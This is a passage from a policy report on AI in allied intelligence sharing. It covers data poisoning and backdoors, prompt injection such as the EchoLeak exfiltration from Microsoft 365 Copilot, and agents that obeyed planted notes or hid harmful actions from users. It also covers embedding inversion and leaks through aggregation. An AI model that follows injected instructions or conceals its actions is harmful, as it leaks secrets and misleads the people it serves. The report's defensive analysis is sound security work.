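Later work removed the need to obtain the weights. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the provider trains a model before release to repeat questions from its training data when given a secret instruction. The model then also repeats questions that a customer later uses to fine-tune it. By querying the fine-tuned model, Zhang and colleagues recovered up to 76.3 per cent of 5,000 such questions word for word, and up to 94.9 per cent when they knew the opening words. Intelligence analysts' questions can be as sensitive as the answers, since the questions show what their service does not know.

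The attack depends on a common default setting that trains the model to predict the questions as well as the answers. A ministry could change that setting, but that would not protect a model trained on whole reports. Zhang and colleagues also tried longer fine-tuning, differential privacy and a search for suspicious behaviour. None protected the model well without making it much less useful.

A different paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), recommends that model providers publish checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Norway could use it to check that nobody had tampered with the model on the way from the supplier, but not to check that the supplier is honest.

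### Provenance records, signatures and tests

A provenance record lists where each item came from, who labelled it and who has changed it since, but it cannot show that the item is true. It is most useful after partners discover a problem, when they can find every record from the same camera or contractor, remove them and retrain the model. Without it, they might have to discard a whole country's contribution.

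Digital signatures protect these records and the data themselves. A camera or an official signs a file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed. If the drone signs its video during the flight, an intruder in the archive cannot alter a frame without making the signature invalid. The intruder can still change an unsigned label, so the labellers have to sign their work too. Signatures do not help if the drone films an inflatable decoy launcher, or if an insider who is authorised to sign falsifies the data.

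Partners can also test the finished model on data kept out of training. A group of five could train one model on everyone's data and five more that each leave out one partner's data, then compare the results. This finds contributions that make the model generally worse, but it finds a backdoor only if the test data contain the trigger. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability.

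Scanners try to work out a backdoor's trigger from the model itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 per cent. The scanner did less well when the hidden behaviour varied, and it cannot certify that a large frontier model is free of backdoors.

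Another scanning method gives investigators clues instead of the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose safeguards failed when a prompt appeared between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method pointed to role-play in archaic language, but none of the prompts it found activated the backdoor.

No inspection can find every backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that in a large class of networks, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that is statistically undetectable even to someone who has all the weights. The trainer can then find very different inputs that the model treats as almost the same. An ally that receives only a finished model therefore has to rely partly on evidence about who trained it and how.

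### Robust averaging and the unusual partner

When partners exchange updates, the coordinator can limit the damage from a bad one by replacing the ordinary average with a method that extreme values affect less. Suppose that five partners propose changes of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 11 to one weight. The mean is

(1.0 + 1.1 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 11) ÷ 5 = 3.0

One partner has tripled the change that the other four wanted. The median, the middle value when the numbers are in order, is 1.0. The coordinator can calculate the median separately for every weight in the model.

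The median protects the group only while most of its members are honest, and it does nothing for two partners:

| Proposed changes | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 11 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 11, 11 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| 1.0, 1.1, 11, 11, 11 | 7.0 | 11 |
| 1.0, 11 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

A patient attacker can also propose 1.1 in every round, which looks normal, and let small shifts add up.

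Now suppose that all five partners are honest and the 11 comes from Norway. The other four photograph ships in warmer seas, while Norway has the only pictures of ships covered in ice. The weight helps the model recognise such ships, so training on Norway's pictures changes it a lot. The median is still 1.0, so the coordinator discards Norway's contribution. The shared model remains poor at recognising ships in the Arctic, even though the other partners may have wanted Norway in the group to improve this.

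The coordinator could investigate an extreme update instead of ignoring it. If Norway's update improves the model's results on Arctic photographs, the group should probably keep it. But the other partners may have no such photographs to test it on, and Norway may have joined a federated project because it did not want to hand over its own.

Robust averaging also conflicts with secure aggregation, because the coordinator sees only the sum of the partners' updates and cannot calculate a median from it. Partners who want both protections need more complicated cryptography.

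### Poisoning as a tool of statecraft

In a memorandum published in April 2026, Hershkovitz argues that poisoning offers states advantages over older methods such as cyberattacks and propaganda. A cyberattack usually requires access to a protected system, and propaganda works only if people see it. A poisoner can leave false material where developers are likely to collect it, and it may later affect the answers that officials get from a tool they trust. A backdoor can also stay inactive until a crisis. Hershkovitz advises governments to assume that some poisoning will happen and to test how analysts behave when AI output is plausible but unreliable.

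The memorandum illustrates this with four cases, none of which involves a defence system. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages by sending it similar ones. This was a real but crude attack on a working system. The case of Wikipedia and LAION, a public collection of images, comes from research on what an attacker could do, and the case of a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, also comes from research.

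The fourth case is the closest to statecraft. The Pravda network, which has links to Russia, placed manipulated material in sources including Wikipedia. Hershkovitz says developers may later collect this material for training, or retrieval systems may find it. This does not show that the material changed a model's behaviour.

The memorandum's summary calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but a later chapter says that attacks on the training of language models "remain largely theoretical in deployed LLMs". It also says studies have repeatedly found that the best detectors do only slightly better than chance at realistic levels of poisoning, but the only study it cites for this is about AI systems that write code.

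The argument about what states could gain from poisoning is therefore much better supported than any claim that they have already poisoned a military model. None of the four cases involves defence, but that is only slightly reassuring, because a good backdoor stays hidden until someone uses it, and a government that found one would have reasons not to disclose it.

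## Can an AI assistant disclose files its user may not see?

An alliance can avoid many of the risks of training a language model on its reports by using a retrieval system, which keeps the reports in an archive and gives the model relevant passages each time someone asks a question. But the software has to choose from an archive that no single user is allowed to read in full. If it chooses passages the user isn't allowed to read, or if a passage contains hidden instructions, the assistant can disclose a secret in plain words, without anyone having to reconstruct it from a model's weights.

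### From a question to an answer

Suppose Britain and Norway share an archive and an AI assistant, and Norway adds a report on a Russian submarine. Norway has released the paragraphs on the sonar and the sailing date to Britain, but the paragraph about an informant at the shipyard is for Norwegians only.

The software splits the report into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model's developers trained it to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so "the boat left port" and "a submarine sailed" get similar lists although they have no words in common. The software stores these lists in an index that links each one to its passage.

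When a British analyst asks how anyone knows about the new sonar, the software turns his question into an embedding too and looks for passages whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction. For two lists a and b, a common measure is

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

If each list had only two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) and a passage at (0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.96. A passage at (1, 0) would score 0.8 and rank lower. The software sends the question and the highest-scoring passages, perhaps ten, to a language model, which writes the answer.

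Permissions matter at every step:

| Step | What the software has to check |
|---|---|
| Splitting the report | Each passage carries its paragraph's marking, or the stricter one if it spans two paragraphs |
| Searching the index | The user's nationality, clearance and need-to-know cover the passage |
| Sending passages to the model | The owner has not withdrawn permission since the software built the index |
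| Delivering the answer | Nothing goes to anyone except the person who asked, unless the rules allow it |

### Searching with the wrong rights

The software needs an account that can read the whole archive, because it has to index everything. The simplest design uses the same account for searches. The British analyst's search then also returns the Norwegian paragraph, which is probably the best match because it explains how Norway learned of the sonar. The model writes in its answer that the information came from a shipyard worker. The analyst has broken no rule, but he has received information from a paragraph he could not have opened himself.

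Programmers call software in this position a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler that overwrote a company's file of billing records when a user without access to that file named it as the output file.

Developers sometimes instruct the model not to disclose reserved material. But the material is still in the model's input, and the analyst may get at it by rephrasing his question, on purpose or by accident. For example, he could ask whether the source works for the navy, and then whether the source works in a port. It is much safer to have a check outside the model withhold the material, because the model cannot disclose a passage it never received, unless someone also trained it on the report.

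### The US Army's memo of September 2025

The US Army found this kind of fault in a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a system that combines data from soldiers, sensors and vehicles for commanders. Anduril, an American maker of drones and military software, was building it with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies.

Any authorised user of the U.S. Army's NGC2 prototype could reach all applications and data, whatever their clearance or need-to-know, and the system kept no log of what they did, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo* (2025). "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," wrote Gabriele Chiulli, the official responsible for authorising the prototype, in a memo dated 5 September 2025. The prototype also ran other companies' applications that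 the Army had not assessed, one of which had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code. The memo warned of insider threats, outside attacks and "data spillage", according to Collins (2025) in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*.

These were ordinary access-control failures in a system that combines data, and nobody had to attack a model to exploit them. An AI assistant would make the same failures more harmful because it can find the right passage in seconds, while a curious user browsing an open archive has to know where to look.

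Anduril replied that it had already dealt with the problems and that the memo described an outdated version. Palantir said no one had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army rank and reduce the vulnerabilities. According to Collins, he also said the Army had addressed the problems immediately. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, gave the most specific account, saying the company had switched on features that its software already had but the first prototype did not use (Washington Technology, *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time since July*, 2025).

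Luckey's explanation is plausible for an early prototype, but without logs the Army could not easily tell whether anyone had already read files they should not have seen. Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to the memo itself and said staff should raise such concerns in conversation, though an ally deciding whether to connect its data would probably prefer them in writing.

By August 2026, NGC2 contained more than 40 applications. Army officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans and a risk assessment before use (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). In a recent test, monitoring tools quarantined an application that behaved unusually. These measures deal with unsafe software. To control who sees which files, the Army wants attribute-based access control, which decides each request from facts such as the user's nationality and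 the file's release marking. In October 2025, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey described this as a goal that depended on labelling the data (GovCIO Media, *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*).

Even within the American military, each network's commander decides which risks to accept and need not honour another commander's approval, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Army Blocks Air Force’s AI Program Over Data Security Concerns* explains. In April 2025, Chiulli blocked the Air Force's chatbot, NIPRGPT, from Army networks because of concerns about security and data governance. A shared British-Norwegian assistant would need approval from two governments.

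### Instructions hidden in a document

Correct permissions do not stop prompt injection, because the attacker exploits access that the user already has. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish a passage it should summarise from an instruction it should follow.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the first known prompt injection that could steal data from an AI product in commercial use, Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider sends an employee an email that looks like normal business but contains instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asks Copilot about internal matters, it retrieves the email along with confidential files. It then follows the instructions by putting details from the files into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's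 program automatically tries to load the image, and that request sends the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

The EchoLeak attack got past Microsoft's separate defences against suspicious emails, links in answers and images from unknown sites. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw and reported it in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before Aim published the details in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Copilot now removes certain links and embedded images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of some of its answers. These changes closed the route that EchoLeak used, but the model still processes data and instructions together.

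A closed military network would have stopped the last step, because the image request could not have reached an outside server. But it would not keep hostile text out, because intelligence archives contain much material written by adversaries, such as intercepted messages and captured documents. Russia could plant instructions in a file that it expects Norway to seize. The assistant might then leave a warning out of a summary, or copy a Norwegian paragraph into a document that British users can open.

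### How current models do on injection tests

Injection is most dangerous when the assistant is an agent, meaning it can also take actions such as sending messages or editing files. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. Some attempts succeeded against each of the 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

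The competitors could see the agent's conversation up to that point, which a real attacker usually cannot. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who adapt over several turns. Successes kept rising in proportion to attempts until the competition ended, so the competitors had not run out of attacks that worked.

Newer models resist injections better. Injections failed against Claude Opus 5 in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios, The Decoder reported. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a model will face, the true success rate could still be about 2 per cent. In a broader test by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. In September 2026, Anthropic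 described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark.

Attacks succeed more often in harder tests. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* measures attacks on agents doing long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks succeeded 2.4 per cent of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6 per cent against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0 per cent against Claude Fable 5.2, 91.4 per cent against Grok 4.5 and 33.3 per cent against the later Grok 4.7. PromptArmor, a security company, set out to find attacks that work on current models, so its figures probably overstate what an average attacker would achieve. The differences between models are more informative. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which makes Grok, all have agreements to run models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the choice among them could make the risk many times higher or lower.

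The way an agent works matters as much as the model. GPT-5.6 resisted injections typed directly into a chat well but did worse when they arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Retrieved documents belong to the second group. The news site VentureBeat reported an even larger gap for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. In a restricted coding environment, 200 attempts all failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt without extra safeguards succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

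1 − (1 − 0.178)¹⁰ ≈ 86 per cent

The measured success rate was only 78.6 per cent after 200 attempts, so repeated attempts must help on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Safeguards lowered the rate to 57.1 per cent.

In one demonstration, the security company Reco planted a false routing note in a customer record that an agent running Claude Fable 5 was reading. Although its instructions prohibited it from ever following directions found in records, the agent followed the note and looked up an unrelated company's deals. In an archive shared by allies, a note in a British file could similarly cause a Norwegian officer's assistant to look for Norwegian material.

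Developers can train models on known attacks, but a larger collection does not always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reported research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack. A large collection may repeat the same attack many times.

### Recovering text from embeddings

An ally that sends embeddings to a partner or a cloud company can reveal much of the text they were made from, even if it keeps the text itself at home. It might overlook this risk because embeddings look like meaningless numbers. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, recovered between 50 and 70 per cent of the words in the sentences they attacked, though not their order.

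In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model to guess a text from its embedding. Software computed the embedding of each guess and compared it with the target, and the model then corrected the guess, for up to 50 rounds. The method recovered 92 per cent of 32-token passages exactly. On short extracts from hospital notes, it recovered 89 per cent of patients' full names, which the researchers had invented to replace the removed originals. Longer passages were harder to recover. With a commercial embedding model and passages of up to 128 tokens, the method recovered only 8 per cent word for word, although much of the wording was right.

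That attack needs millions of example texts and the ability to query the embedding model. *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) reduced the requirement to about 1,000 texts paired with their embeddings. Its reconstructions were less exact but still revealed key information. An ally in a joint system would already have such pairs, because its own documents are in the index.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* that different embedding models arrange texts in similar patterns. They used this to translate embeddings from an unknown model into those of a model they had, without access to the unknown model or any pairs of texts and embeddings. For some combinations of models, they extracted information about up to 80 per cent of a set of company emails. A thief who copied an index could therefore learn what many of the reports were about, even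 without knowing which software had produced the index.

Adding random noise to embeddings gives some protection. In the 2023 experiments, a small amount of noise cut a score for how closely word sequences in the recovered text matched the original from about 80 to 10 out of 100, and made searches only about 2 per cent worse. But an attacker who expects noise may learn to correct for it, and none of the defences that Chen and colleagues tried against their own attack was effective.

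An index is also small enough to carry away easily. If the 200,000 reports in the earlier example yield a million passages, and each embedding has 1,024 numbers of four bytes, the embeddings take up about 4 gigabytes. Many systems also store the passages beside the embeddings, so a thief can read them without having to reconstruct them. Partners should guard an index as closely as the documents it was built from.

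### Limiting what the assistant can reach and send

The most important defence is to apply the user's permissions before the search. Suppose the British analyst may read one passage in ten, and his permissions have nothing to do with which passages are relevant. If the software selects the ten best matches and then removes the forbidden ones, he gets one on average, and the chance that he gets none is

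0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent

If the assistant filters first, the user gets the ten best passages that he is allowed to read. Filtering first also avoids a smaller leak, because he could infer from an unusually empty answer that Norway holds something on the subject.

A filter can fail, as the Army's prototype showed. Partners can reduce the damage by keeping a separate index for each release group (a set of countries that may see the same material) and locking each index with its own key. Britain and Norway need three, one for each country alone and one for both. A British search then never touches the Norway-only index, even if the filter fails. Five partners can form 31 groups, and each country belongs to 16 of them. The 32 members of NATO could form more than four billion, so a large alliance would have to settle on the few groups it uses most. Each index still needs a filter to enforce need-to-know.

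Logs should record who asked, which passages the software retrieved and what the assistant did with them. Norway will want to see who has read its reports, but Britain may not want Norway to see its analysts' questions, which reveal what they are working on. The two could agree that Norway receives only the passage numbers, the times and a code for each user, although the passage numbers would still show Norway which subjects interest the British. Britain would keep the questions for a joint investigation if something goes wrong.

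Because some injections will succeed, partners also need to limit what an agent can send out. The assistant's display should not load outside images or links automatically, and a person should approve each message that leaves the release group. Microsoft's FIDES goes further by using information-flow control, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. In this kind of design, software outside the model tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that would send it somewhere forbidden. This works even if an injection has manipulated the model, because the outside software decides what to block. It also stops some legitimate work. If the rules bar an agent from sending messages after it has read untrusted text, an analyst who asks for a summary of an intercepted Russian message will have to send the summary to his colleagues himself.

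## What classification should a model and its output carry?

An AI assistant that respects every release marking can still disclose a secret by combining individually harmless passages that its user is allowed to read. This aggregation problem makes the assistant's answers hard to classify. Trained models are even harder to classify because training combines a whole archive.

### Three records and a sailing date

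Suppose a Norwegian frigate will sail on a secret date in a 30-day month. A fuel order shows that it refuels on the 10th, and such frigates sail within six days of refuelling, so the date falls between the 10th and the 16th. Leave records show that the last of the crew return on the 13th, which rules out the first 12 days. The port's booking system lists naval tugs for the 6th, 14th, 22nd and 27th without naming a ship, and only the 14th fits all three records.

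A spy would not need much luck for this to work. Of the 29 wrong dates, 6 fit the fuel order, 17 fit the leave records and 3 fit the tug bookings. If the records are otherwise unrelated, the average number of wrong dates that fit all three is

29 × 6/29 × 17/29 × 3/29 ≈ 0.4

In an alliance, the records may belong to an American fuel depot, the Norwegian navy and a commercial port. Each owner may have classified its own record correctly without knowing that the records together would reveal the date.

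The compilation rule in Obama's order lets officials classify such a combination if what it reveals meets the usual standards for secrecy. ISOO (2026) told agencies in a March notice to follow the order when they use classified information with AI. But the rule only works if an official notices the combination, and an AI assistant can produce a new one for every question without any official seeing it.

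A well-known case of aggregation did not involve AI. In November 2017 Strava, a fitness app, published a world map of its users' exercise routes. Two months later Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, noticed that the routes outlined military bases in places such as Syria and Afghanistan, where few local people used the app. Hundreds of jogs along the same fence show where a base is, even though each one reveals very little by itself. In August 2018 the Pentagon barred deployed personnel from using the location features on their devices.

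### Experiments on combining scattered text

The human effort needed to find and combine pieces of information used to limit aggregation. Language models have greatly reduced that effort. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) wrote profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News from their posts, removed names and direct links, and asked an AI agent to identify the users. The agent correctly identified 226. When it named someone, it was right 90 per cent of the time, and each search cost between one and four dollars.

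These people had linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to find than people who hide their identity. The agent also used clues that a skilled investigator would recognise. But at that price, a foreign service could investigate 10,000 accounts that might belong to sailors for $10,000 to $40,000.

Allies face a related problem if each runs its own assistant, because a user could question them all and combine the answers to uncover a secret. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, gave several AI agents one harmless table each. One table might link customer numbers to names, and another might link the same numbers to purchases. A questioner then tried to infer a secret from the agents' answers, such as a named person's health worries. With only basic step-by-step reasoning, agents running Qwen3-32B protected the secret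 in 31 per cent of cases, and agents running GPT-5 in 70.5 per cent. The questioner started with a correct plan, so a real spy would probably do worse.

Agents protected 89 to 97 per cent of secrets when they considered what the questioner might be trying to work out, but only 53 to 62 per cent of harmless tasks then succeeded. A better compromise was for agents to share their records of past questions and let any one of them veto an answer. This protected 86 to 90 per cent of secrets and let 66 to 70 per cent of harmless tasks succeed. Britain and Norway might reject this method because each would have to show the other what its analysts were asking.

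An assistant can also reveal secrets through its searches. In *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026), agents answered questions using private company documents and the web, while an observer saw only their web searches. In one example, an agent ran a search about a shop's growth in 2020 and then ran another that included the figure 15 per cent. The observer could infer that the shop had grown by 15 per cent.

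One small model leaked private information in 34.0 per cent of tasks. Training that penalised leaks reduced this to 6.5 per cent and also made the model more accurate, whereas training for accuracy alone made leaks worse. If a British AI agent read a Norwegian report and then searched a Japanese shipping database, the database's operator could infer some of the report's contents from the searches.

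Models can also combine facts during training. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and the model could then identify the city as Paris. The effect was unreliable, especially in smaller models. Still, a ministry that deletes every mention of the frigate's sailing date before training cannot be sure that the model won't infer it.

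### What existing rules imply for weights

An American official who writes a document from classified sources must list them and keep the document classified for the longest period that applies to any of them. Contractors must do the same, according to the eCFR, an online edition of American federal regulations. Under these rules, a model trained on 200,000 reports would need a list of 200,000 sources, which would itself be sensitive because it would show what each ally had supplied.

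ISOO's notice bars staff from entering classified information into AI systems not accredited for it, but assigns no classification to weights or outputs. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which American agencies wrote with their Australian, British and New Zealand counterparts, advises that output should generally be "classified at the same level as the input data". "Input data" could mean the user's question, the retrieved passages or the training set, and each reading could lead to a different label.

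Tal Feldman (2026), in *The Collection Fallacy*, argues that rules written for separate records do not fit model weights. His subject is information about Americans. Under interim guidance from November 2024, agencies that fine-tune a model on such information must follow the usual rules on querying, keeping and sharing it. Feldman thinks this will discourage agencies from building their own models and push them toward commercial ones they cannot inspect. He proposes exempting models with verifiable privacy protections.

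He is right that nobody can find and delete one report in a model's weights, but he also says that filters, tests, logs and differential privacy make memorisation increasingly manageable. Filters and logs do nothing once someone has copied the weights, and production chatbots have recited most of a novel despite their safeguards. The case for a special rule is therefore stronger than for a lenient one.

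### Three ways to label a model

A ministry could give a model the highest classification and the narrowest release marking of any document in its training set. The contractor Everforth ECS takes this view, writing that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification". The rule is simple and needs no testing, but one restricted document can stop the whole model from being shared. If each document has a 99.9 per cent chance of being releasable to Japan, independently of the rest, the chance that all n are releasable is

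0.999ⁿ

If each document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being restricted, the chance that a training set contains no restricted documents is 37 per cent for 1,000 documents, 0.7 per cent for 5,000 and practically zero for 200,000. Partners who want to share a model would therefore have to remove the restricted documents before training. Even then, the model's classification may be too low. A model trained on unclassified fuel orders, leave records and port bookings would count as unclassified, although it might reveal a ship's sailing date.

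A ministry could instead test what a model reveals and classify it accordingly. This would let allies share a model that had learned only general patterns from secret reports. But it is hard to prove that a model has learned nothing else. If 3,000 attempts to extract a secret all fail, the true success rate could still be about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, if each of the Pentagon platform's 1.3 million users made one attempt, about 1,300 would succeed.

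The testers would also need to know which secrets to look for. Norway would have to trust American testers or send its own, who might see other countries' secrets. The result would have to remain valid for as long as the secrets mattered, which can be 25 years or more, even as methods of attack improve.

Differential privacy offers a guarantee instead of a test, but it limits the effect of each individual record, and aggregation combines many. One record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^epsilon, but a group of k records can change it by up to e^(k × epsilon). With a strict epsilon of 0.1, the limit is about 1.1 for one record and about 148 for 50 records that point to the same fact.

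Partners could also train separate models for different release groups. Five countries could do this with six models. Each country would have one trained on everything released to it, and a joint staff would have one trained only on what all five may see. No model would then contain a document that any of its users' countries may not receive. The partners would have to pay for six training runs, and the joint model would learn from the least data. Each country would still have to decide which of its own staff may use its model.

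The safest choice for models that cross a border is to keep training sets separate and label each set at least as high as its most sensitive document. Partners can't take back a model once another country has copied it. Tests are more useful for justifying a higher label than a lower one.

### Forty sources and one answer

Labelling an answer is easier if the assistant is a retrieval system, because the software has a record of which passages it sent to the model. It can give the answer the highest classification among those passages and mark it as releasable only to the countries on every passage's release list.

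A model's answer may contain much less than the passages it draws on. Training slides published by the National Academies tell American officials to mark a new document by the highest level of information it contains. An analyst who reads a Top Secret report can therefore write a Secret paragraph about it, if the paragraph leaves out the Top Secret part.

Recent experiments suggest that this is riskier when a model writes the paragraph. Holtzman (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word and told them to write a story without revealing it. The word never appeared, but a second model, choosing between two possibilities, could identify it from the story up to 79 per cent of the time. At that rate, a majority vote over five stories would be right 93 per cent of the time if the errors were independent. When models tried harder to hide the word, they avoided its subject so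 thoroughly that the avoidance revealed it. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports a more serious attack, in which a specially trained attacker extracted complete Social Security numbers from agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The safer rule is to label an answer by everything the model read, and to let a trained official lower the label after checking the text. The official can catch a stated secret but would probably miss a faint statistical trace, so short answers with a fixed format are easier to release than long reports.

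Originator control becomes much harder to apply when an answer draws on many sources. Suppose that a NATO officer's answer draws on forty reports, each from a different originator whose consent he needs before he can pass it on. If each agrees 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all forty agree is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13 per cent

He might argue that only three of the reports affected the answer. The software could check this by leaving out one report at a time and generating the answer again. But if two reports contain the same secret, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so the test would wrongly suggest that neither affected it. Testing every combination would take 2⁴⁰ runs, or about a trillion.

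If Norway refuses consent, a retrieval system can at least answer again without the Norwegian report, whereas a model trained on the report would have to be retrained.

Originators could save time by consenting in advance to certain uses. For example, Norway might let answers include ship positions but never how it learned them. It would then lose the chance to judge each answer, including one that revealed something secret by combining individually harmless positions.

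### What NATO has to settle

A correctly marked answer may still be of little use to an ally that does not know how a model produced it. In May 2026 Major General Paul Lynch, a British marine who directs NATO's intelligence policy, described two member states whose models, trained on different national images and labels, give a commander contradictory reports. He said NATO had to agree on how members train and document models, how they attribute AI products to their sources, and how much confidence each use requires, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*.

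Suppose that a Norwegian model reports a missile launcher with 90 per cent confidence and a Spanish model reports, equally confidently, that there is none. The commander cannot choose between them on those numbers alone. But suppose that past tests show the Norwegian model is right 95 per cent of the time at that score and the Spanish one 70 per cent. If a launcher was as likely as not beforehand and the models err independently, the odds that it is there are

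(0.95 ÷ 0.05) × (0.30 ÷ 0.70) ≈ 8 to 1

The commander can make this calculation only if both countries share their test results, which would also reveal how well their sensors work. The documentation that Lynch wants therefore needs its own classification. If the two models had been trained on the same shared images, their errors would not be independent, so even agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

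NATO also needs classification guides and rules on who may receive what, as Wentling (2026) reported in *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*. For now, commercial satellite data mostly enters the alliance through exceptions and workarounds. Wentling writes that Lynch wanted one common AI model, but Breaking Defense quotes Lynch as asking for "common AI model documentation", a much smaller demand that would let each country keep its own model. Lynch expects the next three years to determine whether NATO sets these standards before the technology overtakes them.

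### Software that assigns classifications

The Pentagon is also trying to use AI to decide how secret a document is. In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of an Air Force system, the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), to begin within six months. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). By late November the department was rolling out the system, Federal News Network reported in *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

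The department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages and wants to share data faster. In its request to industry, the Air Force blamed manual classification for delays, according to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*. The Air Force requires the system to work under Obama's order, which reserves original classification decisions for the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they designate. The software can therefore propose an original classification, but one of these people has to make the decision.

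Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told DefenseScoop that automation could correct labels that are too high or too low. He also warned that it could spread mistakes faster and release pieces of information that are harmless separately but that an adversary could combine. ACME could create another aggregation problem, because a thief who stole a complete reference to what the Pentagon considers secret would know where to look.

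Similar software could prepare releases to allies. The Atlantic Council's *A ten-step guide to transforming intelligence sharing with US allies* (2022) recommended exploring AI to automate foreign disclosure, the process of deciding what another country may receive. For the Norwegian submarine report, such a system might find the sentence about the shipyard, propose a version without it and draft the request to Norway. A disclosure officer would then approve or reject the result.

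To guard against aggregation, the software would also have to compare each release with everything the ally had already received. Not every model can use such a history well. When Patil and colleagues gave agents a record of past questions as well as a list of dangerous combinations, GPT-5's protection rate rose from 76 to 92 per cent, but Qwen3-32B's fell from 36 to 30 per cent.

### Labelling too high and releasing too much

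Published tests of automatic classification show error rates that would matter in practice. In 2025, Gelbard and Hamilton trained language models on declassified American documents for *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*. Their best model identified just over 70 per cent of Top Secret documents and gave the rest too low a label. The training set was small and the scans were poor. Some of the original labels may also have been wrong, in which case the test measured agreement with past officials more than correctness.

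An earlier study, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016), addressed the easier task of separating classified from unclassified messages. It analysed nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s, and its software found 90 per cent of the classified cables with a false-positive rate of just under 11 per cent.

Whether such software is good enough depends on how much worse it is to release a sensitive paragraph than to withhold a harmless one. Suppose an ally asks for 10,000 paragraphs, of which 500 are sensitive, and the software wrongly releases 10 per cent of the sensitive paragraphs and wrongly withholds 11 per cent of the harmless ones. In the table, each harmless paragraph withheld counts as 1 unit of harm, and each sensitive paragraph released counts as 50 or 200.

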